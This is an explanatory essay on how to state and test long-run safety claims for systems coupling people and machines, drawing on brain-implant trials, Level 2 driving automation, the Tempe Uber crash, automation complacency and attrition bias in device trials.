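# Testing and predicting the long-run behaviour of systems that join people and machines

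## What these systems are, and what a safety claim about them must say

A human–machine integrated system is a person and a machine coupled so closely that the system's safety depends on both, and on how they affect each other. Examples include a man who has lost his speech and the implant that turns his brain signals into text, a driver and the self-steering car they watch over, and a doctor and a program that marks suspicious tissue during an examination. The person changes with use, and often the machine does too, so a good test result from before release may not hold five years later.

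An ordinary tool falls outside the definition. A torque wrench, for example, clicks at its set force whoever holds it, so an engineer can test it on a bench. A machine that works alone also falls outside. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), from the engineering society SAE International, sets out the usual scale of driving automation and describes Level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions, "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". Someone testing how such a car drives can mostly ignore the passenger's skill. The boundaries are not sharp, but a workable check is to ask whether the safety figures would change if a different person took over, or if the same person had two years to form habits. If they would, the person is part of the system under test.

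### Three examples

The implant is the most tightly coupled case. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He has 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that drives speech. A decoder, the program that turns signals from the brain or muscles into commands, estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting, and language models then choose the most likely words. Another decoder moves a computer cursor. In the first 22.6 months after surgery, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, most of them with no researcher present, and he kept a full-time job. Such devices remain experimental, and none has US approval for general use (Infobae, *Implantes cerebrales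 en personas con parálisis siguieron captando señales*, 2026).

The driving example is a Level 2 car. The automation handles both steering and speed, and the driver must supervise continually and step in when needed. Despite its name, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is a Level 2 system, as Ott explains in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*.

In the medical example, an endoscopist passes a camera through a patient's bowel while a program watches the same video and marks possible polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctor decides whether to look closer and what to remove. Such a program usually stays fixed between releases, so most of the change from month to month is in the doctor. The implant's decoder, by contrast, retrains during daily use. The car is somewhere between the two. Its driver's habits shift gradually, and its maker replaces the program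 from time to time.

### Loops, drift and the mix of situations

In a closed loop, each part's output becomes the other part's input. When the man with the implant imagines moving his hand, the cursor moves. If he sees it veer, he corrects it, and his correction becomes the decoder's next input. The loop is looser for speech, so Card and colleagues call that side of the system "quasi-open loop", and they saw no temporary dip in performance when they replaced one speech decoder with another. But the speech loop does close over days. He marks each sentence as correct or not, the sentences he confirms go into the training data, and the retrained decoder then affects which way of speaking he finds easiest.

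Co-adaptation occurs when a person and a machine change in response to each other. The same man first voiced his words and later switched to mouthing them silently, which he found less tiring. His speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute. In tests with sentences on a screen, accuracy was above 99% for voiced speech and 96.5% for silent speech. Nobody had told him to switch, and a test programme built around voiced speech would have missed the way he came to use the device. Adaptation by the machine often helps. *Fine-Tuning Strategies for Continual Online EEG Motor Imagery Decoding* (2025) cites work in which such adaptation improved users' control, but also a finding that users learn better when the decoder stays fairly stable. Two learners adjusting to each other may also fail to settle into stable behaviour, and analysing this requires its own mathematics.

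Drift is a wider term for any gradual change in the person, device, program or surroundings after testing. Examples include scar tissue forming around an electrode and a driver's eyesight worsening with age. Attempts to correct drift can add to it. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* compared automatic retraining methods on five years of recordings from an implant. Methods that inferred which target the user was aiming at appeared to keep working over the long run, while methods that only matched the statistics of new signals to old ones appeared to compound their errors.

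The operational profile is the mix of situations in which a system is actually used, including how often each occurs. Engineers more often specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which they built the system. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, call the validation of such domains an open research question. If the domain permits fog, the profile must also give the share of driving hours spent in fog and how many of those hours come at the end of a long shift. The difference matters in practice. The US road-safety regulator has evidence of Tesla crashes in which drivers got no timely warning that fog or other poor visibility had degraded the system, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

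The implant study shows how much the mix matters. In silent speech, the man's word accuracy on prompted sentences was 96.5%. His own sentences averaged about eleven words, so at that accuracy roughly 68% of them should have been completely correct if errors fell independently. In daily use, he marked 53% as completely correct before any editing. Some of that gap probably comes from his strict marking, long run-on utterances and the weaker decoders of the early months. But Card and colleagues also say that accuracy in free conversation did not consistently match the prompted sessions. Fatigue, speed and topic all affected accuracy, and a copying task involves a different mix of these than ordinary life does.

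### Why tests of the parts do not test the pair

Let r(h, m) be the rate of harm when the person is in state h (skill, habits, attention) and the machine is in state m. A bench test of the machine fixes h at the state captured in past recordings. A trial with volunteers lets h change a little but fixes m at that month's version. The rate that matters in year five is r(h₅, m₅), where h₅ depends on every version of the machine the person has used and, if the machine learns, m₅ depends on everything the person has done. Separate tests of the parts measure r at other points. Those values may be close to r(h₅, m₅), but the tests alone cannot show that they are.

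Tests on recorded data cannot show how a person would react to the machine's output. *Tailoring deep learning for real-time brain-computer interfaces* (2025) tested adaptive decoders by replaying stored brain signals as if they were live, and lists among its limitations that it could not examine the feedback a user would see, which can change how the user behaves. The ranking of two machines can reverse once a person is using them. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech implants, draws on models of user and decoder to argue that the best decoder may be the one a person can learn to control steadily and without much effort, which is not necessarily the one with the highest accuracy on recordings.

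The same difficulty appears where the machine only gives advice. Larwood and colleagues describe a hypothetical airport where a program recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. Suppose the recommendation is sound but takes too long to understand. One controller learns to ignore the program, even when its advice is good, while another accepts its output without understanding it, even when its advice is bad. The program's accuracy is the same in both cases. A polyp marker with many false alarms could divide endoscopists in the same way.

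For cars, SAE defines a driver's role as the one expected under the system's design, which is "not necessarily" what the driver does. A driver who neglects the road, for example, still has the role of driver. That is reasonable in a classification, which SAE says is not a safety standard, but a tester who assumes that drivers behave as expected will miss much of the risk. Guidance on how to look for such failures is thin in places. University of York's *Human/machine interactions*, part of a body of guidance on assuring robots and autonomous systems, sets the objective of identifying deviations that arise between people and the system, but its entry under "Practical guidance" is "To be determined."

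### The parts of a testable claim

A claim that a system is "safe" is testable only if the person making it defines the system's boundary, with the human inside it, and names the harms that count. These may be sudden, like a crash or a seizure, or gradual, like dependence on the machine or the loss of unaided skill, which is how well the person does the task when the machine is off. The claim must also include the users, the conditions of use (ideally the whole operational profile) and the period covered. It must include a rate of harm per amount of use, since a count such as "three injuries" is uninformative without the amount of use. It also needs a list of the changes that would void it, because evidence about one configuration does not automatically carry over to the next.

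The table fills in these parts for the car and the polyp marker. The periods and units are illustrations, not recommended values.

| Part of the claim | Driver and Level 2 automation | Endoscopist and polyp-marking program |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Driver, sensors, driving program, warnings, attention monitoring | Endoscopist, program, camera, screen |
| Harms | Deaths and injuries, including those after an override; slower reactions with the automation off | Missed polyps, needless removals; fewer polyps found with the program off |
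| Users | Everyone who drives the model, the inattentive included | All endoscopists in the departments that install it, trainees included |
| Conditions | Roads, weather and light in the proportions drivers meet them | The usual mix of patients, at the usual pace of work |
| Period | Five years from purchase | Three years from first use |
| Rate | Injuries per million kilometres with the system on or just switched off | Missed polyps per 1,000 examinations |
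| Voided by | A new driving program; a change in the warnings | A new program version; a new camera |

### From "the implant is safe" to a number

A first attempt at a testable version might be *fewer than one serious device-caused harm per 1,000 user-years over ten years*, which is a large improvement on "safe" because evidence could contradict it. A user-year is one person using the system for one year, or any equivalent sum, such as two people using it for six months each. "Serious" has a settled meaning in medicine. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026) distinguish seriousness, which concerns outcomes such as hospitalisation, disability or death, from severity, which is how intense an event was.

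BrainGate is the longest-running trial of an implanted brain–computer interface, a device that links brain activity to a computer. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023) reports on the trial's first 14 participants, who together had their implants for 12,203 days, or 33.43 user-years. The investigators recorded 342 adverse events, a term that covers any harm recorded during use or a trial, whether or not the device caused it. They judged 274 of these unrelated to the device. Of the other 68, six were serious, a rate of about 180 per 1,000 user-years, which is far above the proposed limit.

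The trial recorded no serious device-related events under its own primary outcome, which counted them only if they led to removal of the implant, death or permanently increased disability within a year of surgery. Both figures are accurate. They differ only because they use different definitions of harm and different time windows. After more than 18 months without trouble, one participant developed prolonged seizures of unknown cause and needed intensive treatment. His doctors left the implant in, partly because removing it could have increased the risk of further seizures. Whether an implant is removed is therefore a weak measure of safety, although other trials use it too. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* draws on a trial that counted the device as safe if no safety concern led to its removal during the study.

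"Device-caused" is the weakest term in the proposed wording. The six serious events in BrainGate included any that the investigators rated as possibly related to the device or the procedure, so a stricter reading of "caused" would lower the count. It would also exclude harms that the person and machine produce together. In October 2025 a car in driving-assist mode hit a broken-down trailer on a Chinese expressway and killed a family of three. The car had failed to detect the trailer, and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that the official investigation named the driver's over-reliance and distraction as the primary causes. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) covers a death in the United States that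 a "device-caused" count might also exclude. An override can be the driver's error alone or a response to something the car did, and only an investigation can establish which. It seems better to count every serious harm to which the coupling of person and machine contributed, and to have independent reviewers judge each case.

The wording also omits slow harm and the loss of a function the user has come to rely on. Xing and colleagues describe a woman in Utrecht who used an implant at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was her only way to start a conversation. Her control then became unreliable, and she stopped using it 7.5 years after surgery, though no one found a technical fault. A count of device-caused injuries would not include this loss. Xing and colleagues treat such an interruption as a safety concern when it risks real harm or leaves no effective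 fallback, meaning whatever takes over when the normal system fails or stops. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) proposes the term "neuroadaptive overfitting" for a subtler problem, in which adaptation improves short-term signs, such as low effort or quick acceptance, while the user's agency or long-term benefit declines. This is not yet an established condition, but a claim limited to serious injuries would not cover it.

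A rate of harm also depends on its denominator. The man in Card and colleagues' study contributed about 1.8 user-years by the calendar, but his 3,800 hours of use amount to only 0.43 of a year. A harm that occurs only while the decoder is running would therefore look four times rarer per calendar year than per year of use. Neither measure suits surgical risks, which are incurred once per operation. Two BrainGate participants had seizures four days after their operations, and another had a blood clot in the lung on the third day, while doctors were withholding his usual anticoagulant. Longer follow-up lowers the rate of such events without making anyone safer. If all 14 participants had gone on to ten years with no further serious event, the figure of 180 per 1,000 would have fallen to 43.

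"Over ten years" is also imprecise, because a thousand people using the implant for one year each would supply 1,000 user-years of data but no information about year ten. The longest-followed participant in Rubin and colleagues' report had the implant for 1,994 days, about five and a half years, and Infobae gives 7.3 years as the longest recording in a later BrainGate analysis. An average rate also hides differences between users. Both participants with early seizures had previous brain injuries.

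Finally, the wording does not specify which version of the implant it covers. Card and colleagues changed the speech decoder's architecture on day 600 and reported data up to day 678, so the newer design accounts for at most 78 days of that record. Xing and colleagues propose logging exposure separately for each hardware and software version, because an event after an update may otherwise be counted against the wrong version. A decoder that retrains every day would have a new version daily, so the sensible unit is probably the retraining procedure together with its limits. Regulators have begun to require new evidence after updates. Under China's new mandatory standards, any update that affects autonomous driving control must go through safety validation, including road tests, according to an industry official quoted by City News Service.

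A fuller version of the claim might run as follows:

> Adults with paralysis who use this implant at home, with a trained carer and a tested fallback, suffer fewer than one serious harm per 1,000 user-years in each of the ten years after surgery. The count includes every serious harm that the device, its decoder or a sudden loss of its use contributed to. Surgical harms have a separate limit, set per operation. Yearly tests with the device off show no more loss of communication than the disease explains. The claim no longer applies if the maker changes the electrodes, the decoder's design or how the decoder retrains.

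Even this does not specify how confident anyone must be that the rate is below the limit. The sentence about yearly tests would be hard to check in ALS, because the disease takes speech away with or without an implant, and BrainGate had no control group. Evidence from year ten is also scarce. Xing and colleagues mention one participant followed for ten years, in a five-person study of electrical stimulation through brain implants.

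Someone who must approve such a system now therefore faces three questions. What can be predicted about the person and the machine in year ten from how they behave in year one? What can testing establish about a rare harm, given the number of user-years a trial can cover? What can stand in for prediction and testing where both fall short? The options are limits on the machine's output, a slow, monitored release, a written safety argument with its evidence (an assurance case), or trust in the people responsible.

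## How a device and the body it is joined to change over the years

After surgery, the tissue around an implant reacts to it, the electrodes can move, the materials wear, the brain's signals shift and the user's illness may advance. Some of these changes take years, which leaves time to retrain the decoder, while others happen in an evening. Most of the human evidence concerns the Utah array, a small silicon chip with needle-like electrodes that surgeons press into the surface of the brain.

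### Slow wear and sudden faults

Electrodes that enter the brain can injure small blood vessels, and the tissue responds with inflammation and scarring. Researchers can't observe this directly in a living user, so they look for signs of it in electrical measurements. Hahn, Stein and colleagues (2025) tracked impedance, an electrode's resistance to alternating current, in *Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants*. Impedance rose sharply after surgery and then fell gradually. Scarring may explain the rise, and Hahn and colleagues suggest that decaying insulation may explain the fall. The recorded spikes, which are brief electrical pulses from neurons, also got smaller over time, but the background noise shrank at a similar rate, so the spikes stayed about as easy to detect.

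The skin can also react to an implant. BrainGate's arrays connect to the outside through a pedestal, a socket fixed to the skull that passes through the scalp. Xing and colleagues report that irritation and other skin changes around the incision or pedestal made up 35 of the trial's 68 device-related adverse events.

Implants that surgeons have removed provide direct evidence of wear. Xing and colleagues describe an examination of 980 electrodes from ten arrays that had spent between 956 and 2,130 days in three people. The examination showed changes to the coatings, insulation, shafts and tips. Impedance correlated with several measures of damage for one electrode material, but the relationship varied between materials and arrays, so clinics cannot rely on routine impedance checks to judge wear.

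Implanted electrodes may move only slightly, or they may move a lot within weeks. In SWITCH, a trial of a device that sits inside a vein in the head, the far end of the electrode had shifted by an average of 0.45 mm among the four people implanted, and scans at 12 months showed no blocked veins. Neuralink's first human participant received his implant in January 2024, and that May the company disclosed that some of the flexible threads carrying the electrodes had pulled out of his brain in the weeks after surgery. This left him with fewer working electrodes and slower control of the cursor. Neuralink said that software changes then raised his performance above its earlier level. This is one company's account of one person, but it shows a fault that even a short trial would catch.

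Some sudden faults begin outside the brain. On day 181, a BrainGate participant accidentally struck her pedestal against her headboard. The number of electrodes detecting spikes dropped, then slowly and partly recovered. Another participant's count jumped when the team repaired the pedestal with conductive epoxy on day 190, then collapsed again on day 323 for unknown reasons. In a third case, the surgeons had apparently left the wire bundle under tension, so the electrode tips may have rested mostly on the brain's surface instead of inside it. *Long-term intracortical microelectrode array performance in a human*, which covers one person over five years, also describes several abrupt signal disruptions.

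Even when the hardware is sound, the pattern of neural activity that accompanies an intended movement changes from day to day. Hahn and colleagues modelled how the signal at each electrode varied with the direction in which the participant wanted to move a cursor, and compared the models across days. For 8 of the 11 arrays they could test, the average correlation stayed above 0.6 for days within a month of each other, which is often stable enough for a decoder from one day to work the next. Some of the change probably came from participants imagining the movement differently or doing a different task, so these figures mix drift in the device with drift in the person.

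The effect of illness is harder to isolate. Some researchers have suggested that very late-stage ALS weakens signals in the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. Six of the 14 BrainGate participants had ALS, and Hahn and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of working electrodes and how much these people could still move, speak or use their eyes. But none of the six had reached the completely locked-in state, in which a person can't move even their eyes, so the study provides little evidence about the stage at which an implant would matter most. The Utrecht woman whose control failed after 7.5 years also had ALS. Her use of the implant had begun to decline after about the sixth year. There was no technical fault, so the disease is a possible but unproven cause.

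Illness can also disable parts of the system that don't depend on the electrodes. Casey Harrell, whose speech implant Card and colleagues describe, turns on cursor control by looking at a button on the screen. If he lost control of his eyes, he would need another way to turn it on, even if the signals from his brain were still good.

### Twenty arrays in fourteen people

Hahn and colleagues' study is the largest record of how such implants age in people. It covers 20 arrays of 96 electrodes each, implanted between 2004 and 2019. The journal version, published in *Nature Medicine* in November 2026, has 2,289 recording sessions and a longest record of 7.3 years, compared with 2,319 sessions and 7.6 years in the 2025 preprint. The main averages are the same, judging by Infobae's report on the journal version.

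The study's measure of hardware health is yield, the share of an array's electrodes that detect at least two spikes a second. Mean yield over the whole record was 35.6%. It fell from 41% in the first three months of recording to 34% in the last three, a relative drop of about a sixth.

That loss is the change between the start and end of each person's participation, however long it lasted, so it is not a rate of ageing. The arrays stayed in for between 296 and 2,780 days, which means "the last three months" falls within the first year for one participant and in the eighth for another. Dividing the loss by an average duration would give a yearly rate that may not apply to any participant.

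Yield fell sharply within the first year in three arrays, each in a different person. One was connected to the pedestal that was struck and another to the pedestal that was repaired; the cause of the third decline is unknown. Many other arrays held roughly steady or declined gradually, and a few improved. One of the improving arrays gained only after its first year, and Hahn and colleagues note that first-year trends did not always predict later ones. This is probably the study's most discouraging finding for anyone hoping to forecast year ten from year one, although the overall results were good.

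Yield is also an imperfect guide to whether a person can use the device. To measure usefulness more directly, the team fitted a standard decoder to recordings from cursor tasks and split its output on each attempt into a part pointing at the target (signal) and the remainder (noise). The ratio of the two, which they call the decoding signal-to-noise ratio (dSNR), averaged 6.29 for able-bodied people using a mouse. A typical array reached about a third of that, and three arrays peaked above 4.5. Average dSNR rose slightly, by 0.34, between the start and end of recording, even as average yield fell. Yield and dSNR had a correlation of 0.52, so yield accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in dSNR. One participant had low yield but good decoding, because the decoder could use faint activity that did not register as separate spikes.

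The measures diverged widely for the participant who struck her headboard. Her implant appears in the yield data as an early failure, but *Neural control of cursor trajectory and click by a human with tetraplegia* (2011) reports that she used it to move and click a cursor 1,000 days after surgery.

Eleven of 14 arrays kept dSNR above 1, the study's threshold for meaningful decoding, throughout the participant's time in the trial. This figure excludes the first five participants, for whom the team lacked suitable high-quality recordings, so it is not the success rate for everyone who had the operation. Two of the three arrays with sharp early declines belonged to people in the excluded group. The exclusion was made for a technical reason and may well have introduced no bias, but the excluded arrays were also the oldest, and manufacturing methods changed over the 15 years.

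### Why an average says little about the next user

The mean loss across the 20 arrays would have been about seven points whether every array had lost seven points or 17 had lost nothing and three had lost 47 each. A decoder that adapts to slow decline would suit the first case, but the second would require a fallback, because a few users would lose much of their signal within months while most noticed nothing. BrainGate's record lies between these extremes, and its three sharp declines contribute heavily to the spread.

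Yield varied widely between arrays from the outset, with a standard deviation of 20.5 percentage points around a mean of 35.6%. If yields followed a bell curve, a forecast for one new array would have to range from about zero to nearly 80% to be right 95% of the time. More sessions with the same people would barely narrow that range, because the two thousand recordings came from only 14 people, and that is the sample size for predicting how the next person will fare.

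The frequency of early declines is similarly uncertain. Three of 14 participants is 21%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 51%. Even that range applies to future users only if they resemble the first 14 and neither the surgery nor the device has changed. But later arrays had electrodes 1.5 mm long, compared with 1 mm in most of the early ones, and the newer arrays generally decoded better.

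There is limited evidence that some brains suit implants better than others, so screening may not solve the problem. One participant had two arrays in the same brain region; one was among the best in the study, while the other never recovered useful decoding after its first year. Hahn and colleagues list possible reasons for the variation, including exact placement, surgical technique, manufacturing and the tissue's reaction, but they could not determine which mattered.

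### Electrodes that deliver current

Some implants also send signals into the brain, which puts further stress on the tissue and electrodes. *Long-term safety and efficacy of intracortical microstimulation in humans*, by Greenspon, Hobbs and colleagues, followed five people with spinal cord injuries who each had two electrode arrays in the brain area that registers touch on the hand. UPMC (2026), the medical centre that announced the results in July, calls this the longest-running safety study of such stimulation in people. The implants stayed in for two to ten years, 27 years in total, and delivered more than 168 million pulses.

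The investigators recorded no serious adverse events from the stimulation, although 27 implant-years is too little to show that such events are rare. At the end, 64% (± 13 points) of the electrodes still reliably produced a sensation of touch, after a decrease of about 21%. In the participant with the ten-year implant, the figure was 60%. The sensations stayed in the hand and changed little in quality. The loss of working electrodes in this study was mostly gradual and left a useful sense of touch.

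The electrodes that still worked needed more current. The smallest current a participant could feel rose by about 3.5 microamperes a year, or 35 microamperes over a decade if the rate stayed constant. Xing and colleagues report that the rise varied considerably between electrodes and participants. If a device's settings stayed fixed, the sensations it produced would grow fainter. A device that raised its output to compensate would eventually deliver currents that nobody had tested in its first year. A safety claim for such a device should state the highest current it may reach, because the starting current applies only to the early years.

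Xing and colleagues count 53 events in which a sensation occasionally outlasted the stimulation. Most were shorter than ten seconds, the longest was about nine and a half minutes, and none was painful. The five people received a total of 623 hours of stimulation, in intermittent, closely monitored sessions with preset limits and stopping rules. A user who wore such a device all day could pass that total in about two months. Twenty-seven years of implantation is therefore strong evidence about living with the electrodes but much weaker evidence about continuous stimulation.

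### When the decoder hides the drift

Harrell's record of more than 3,800 hours of home use is the best available evidence about daily life with a high-performance implant. From day 281, his carers could connect the system without a researcher present, and his average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. He communicated about 183,000 sentences during the study, and he rated their accuracy higher in the later months.

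The hardware appears to have aged well. On each of Harrell's four arrays, more than 90% of electrodes detected spikes throughout the 19 months of recordings. This is far above the BrainGate average. The definitions of yield are close enough for the gap to be striking, but the comparison is imperfect because his arrays have a different coating and sit in a different part of the motor cortex. Card and colleagues also compared the pattern of activity across electrodes when he spoke on different days. On three arrays, the patterns stayed similar (above 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical) even between days more than 18 months apart. The fourth array responded little to speech.

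His decoder continually corrects for change, so stable accuracy does not necessarily mean that his signals are stable. After he has spoken five or six sentences on a new day, the software creates an adjustment specific to that day. It then trains a revised decoder on about two-thirds of his new sentences and keeps it only if it does better on the rest. The system also resets its thresholds for detecting spikes several times a day. The researchers made larger changes too, including replacing both the speech and the cursor decoders. A slow loss of signal might therefore not affect accuracy until it was too large for the software to correct for.

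For this reason, a tester should ask for the uncorrected measurements (yield, firing rates, similarity between days) as well as the accuracy figures. Calibration time is also useful because it shows how much work the user must do to keep performance up. For Harrell's cursor, it fell from about 17 minutes a day to 9 after the change of decoder.

Even this unusually full record has gaps. Harrell used the system on 364 of the 397 days after independent use began, and Card and colleagues do not know why he skipped the other 33. He may have been travelling, or the system may have been working badly. They also have no data from the periods when he switched on a privacy mode that stops recording. Participants should be free to create both kinds of gap, but the accuracy figures cover only the speech that the system recorded. One man's 22 months of use also cannot show what will happen to other people,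 or to him in year ten, though he was still using the system on day 874, for a filmed demonstration.

### When participants are missing from the results

Gaps of this sort matter far more when all of a participant's data are missing. PRIMA is a 2 mm chip that surgeons place under the retina of people who have lost their central vision to geographic atrophy, an advanced form of age-related macular degeneration. Glasses project near-infrared light onto the chip, which stimulates the surviving retinal cells. The device is already on sale in Europe, according to the BrightFocus Foundation, so its long-term results matter to buyers as well as researchers.

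In the trial, 38 people received the implant. After 36 months, the investigators could assess 27 of them for safety and only 18 for benefit, according to *A brain implant is not a product until it lasts* (BCI, Decoded, 2026), which cites the manufacturer's announcement. Of those 18, 14 could read at least 15 more letters on an eye chart than before surgery, which gives the company's headline result of 78%.

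The figure for the original 38 people depends on the 20 without a result. It would be 14 of 38 (37%) if none of them had improved that much, and 34 of 38 (89%) if all of them had. NZ Optics reports that 26 of the 32 people assessed at 12 months had improved by at least 0.2 logMAR, or about ten letters. The same calculation for that date gives a much narrower range, from 68% to 84%. The range widened from 16 percentage points to 53 because people dropped out of the assessment, and it would have widened even if every chip were working perfectly. The headline percentages at 12 and 36 months are not directly comparable, since the later one uses a stricter threshold.

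A device can also seem to improve because participants drop out. Suppose that at month 12, 20 participants can read 10 more letters than before surgery and 18 can read 30 more. The average gain is about 19.5 letters. If the first 20 then drop out and nobody's sight changes, the average gain at month 36 will be 30 letters.

Counting the missing 20 as failures would be just as wrong. Most people with this disease are elderly, and some of the 20 may have died or become too ill to travel for reasons unrelated to the implant. Others may have stopped coming because the device did little for them. BCI, Decoded calls for an explanation of each absence and a statement of whether the trial's comparisons over time follow the same individuals. If the 12-month scores of those who later dropped out matched the scores of the people who stayed, the 78% would be easier to believe, although some of the missing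 could still have got worse since.

The company also reports no new safety concern between months 12 and 36, based on the 27 people it could assess at month 36. A regulator should ask first about the other 11. A participant with a painful eye might be more likely to come back for treatment, or might go to a local hospital that never tells the investigators.

The problem also affects BrainGate's long record. When Hahn and colleagues plotted the share of arrays that kept at least 20% yield over three years, they left out any array with no recordings in a given period. If participants with failing arrays tended to leave earlier, the later points on that curve would overstate how well the arrays lasted. The trial's long-run averages also depend increasingly on the few people who stayed longest.

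### What animals can and cannot add

Researchers can examine an animal's tissue at a chosen time, but human tissue usually becomes available only when surgeons remove an implant or the user dies. Examining animal tissue has revealed changes that electrical checks missed. Xing and colleagues reported that in sheep with the same type of vein implant as the SWITCH participants, tissue grew over the device and the vessel wall changed shape unevenly while impedance stayed stable. Such findings can show a trial team what to look for on scans, or rule out a design before anyone implants it in a person.

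Animals are much less reliable for predicting how often an implant will fail in people. More than half of the BrainGate arrays kept at least 20% yield over the first three years. Hahn and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in monkeys, where fewer than 15% did. A forecast for people based on those monkeys would have been far too pessimistic, and the next forecast from animals could be too optimistic.

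In October 2026 Paradromics (2026), which is developing a fully implantable device, announced more than four years of stable recording in two sheep and nearly two years in another six. It saw no electrode movement in the first two. This is encouraging for the materials, but BCI, Decoded points out that the announcement links to no paper and gives too little detail for outsiders to check the decoding results. The sample is also very small: with two successes out of two, the failure rate could still be as high as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level. The four-year sheep carried modules representative of the electrode technology, and the full system has a shorter record.

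Sheep also cannot report that a sensation has become fainter or that the device has become tiring to use. They do not have ALS, and they do not come to depend on the implant to communicate. Durability tests in animals therefore cover the device and its immediate surroundings, but not how a user's skills and habits change over years of use.

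## How the person changes: reliance, lost skill and failing attention

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the others to an operator. The operator of a chemical plant then spends most of a shift watching, and takes over when something has gone wrong. Taking over requires more skill than running the plant normally, but the operator has had less practice, because the automation does the routine work that used to provide it.

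Bainbridge had few data of her own and took most of her examples from process plants, but some of her points apply directly to testing. She noted a concern that former manual operators were the first to supervise automated plants, and that later generations could not be expected to have their skills. A trial of a polyp marker among doctors who learned without one may therefore overstate how well their successors will cope when it fails. She also suggested that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

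A person who starts working with a machine can change in at least five ways. The time scales below are rough because few studies follow the same people for years.

| Change in the person | Usual time scale | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Attention falls when faults are rare | Minutes to hours | Eyes leave the task; responses to faults come late |
| Reliance grows after a run of successes | Days to months | The person checks less and accepts more wrong outputs |
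| The person takes more risk when they feel protected | From the moment they notice the protection | Higher speeds, smaller margins, harder tasks attempted |
| Skill decays without practice | Weeks to years | Slower or worse work with the machine off |
| The machine's errors shape the person's judgement | Within one session; persistence is uncertain | The person's own errors start to lean the same way as the machine's |

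### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge, drawing on experiments from 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a nearly uneventful display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it, so the operator may see nothing unusual until the fault is beyond control. An implant's decoder can hide a weakening signal in the same way.

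A death in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when a system depends on this kind of watching. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to step in if needed, when it hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and footage from a camera facing the operator.

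The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. About six seconds before the crash, the operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The car travelled nearly 100 metres before she looked up again, about one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

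The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency, the lapse in monitoring that can develop when automation usually works. They also found that Uber's decisions had contributed. The company had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Its software would not brake hard to soften a crash it could no longer avoid, so the operator had to act. Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars, and it rarely reviewed the recordings that would have shown whether the remaining operator was watching the road. After the crash, it restored the second operator and began monitoring attention in real time.

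The half-hour limit does not explain this case well, because the car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes and the operator had been distracted by her phone throughout the trip. She was on her second loop of an established test route, so it is more likely that she had stopped expecting to have to intervene. A test of how long drivers can concentrate would not have detected that change in her expectations.

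### Reliance and the feeling of protection

Checking a machine less after many successes can be reasonable. Suppose a person has used a machine n times without a failure and estimates the chance of failure next time as 1/(n + 2), a standard rule. If a missed failure would be 100 times as bad for them as the effort of a check, checking stops being worthwhile after about 98 successes. This reasoning goes wrong if conditions change, for instance after a software update, or if someone else suffers most of the harm, as the pedestrian did in Tempe. A person who has stopped checking may also miss the small failures that would have raised their estimate.

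In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) observed drivers coming to rely on automation. They lent 20 volunteers cars with automated features for a month. Drivers whose cars could both keep to their lane and control their speed (Level 2 automation) were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a one-day test drive would overestimate how well drivers supervise a Level 2 car.

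Protection can also change how much risk a person chooses to take. In a study of Munich taxis, Aschenbrenner and Biehl compared cars with and without anti-lock brakes, which help a driver keep control during hard braking. Drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and had about as many accidents as the others. Riskier driving doesn't always cancel the benefit of a safety device, and seat belts clearly save lives. But a safety estimate that assumes people will drive as they did before is probably too optimistic.

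### Skill without practice

Bainbridge described how losing skill affects an operator's control of a process. An experienced operator moves the process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether swings on the display come from a fault or from their own clumsy control. Knowledge also fades, because people recall things less easily when they use them less often.

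Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues studied accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026).

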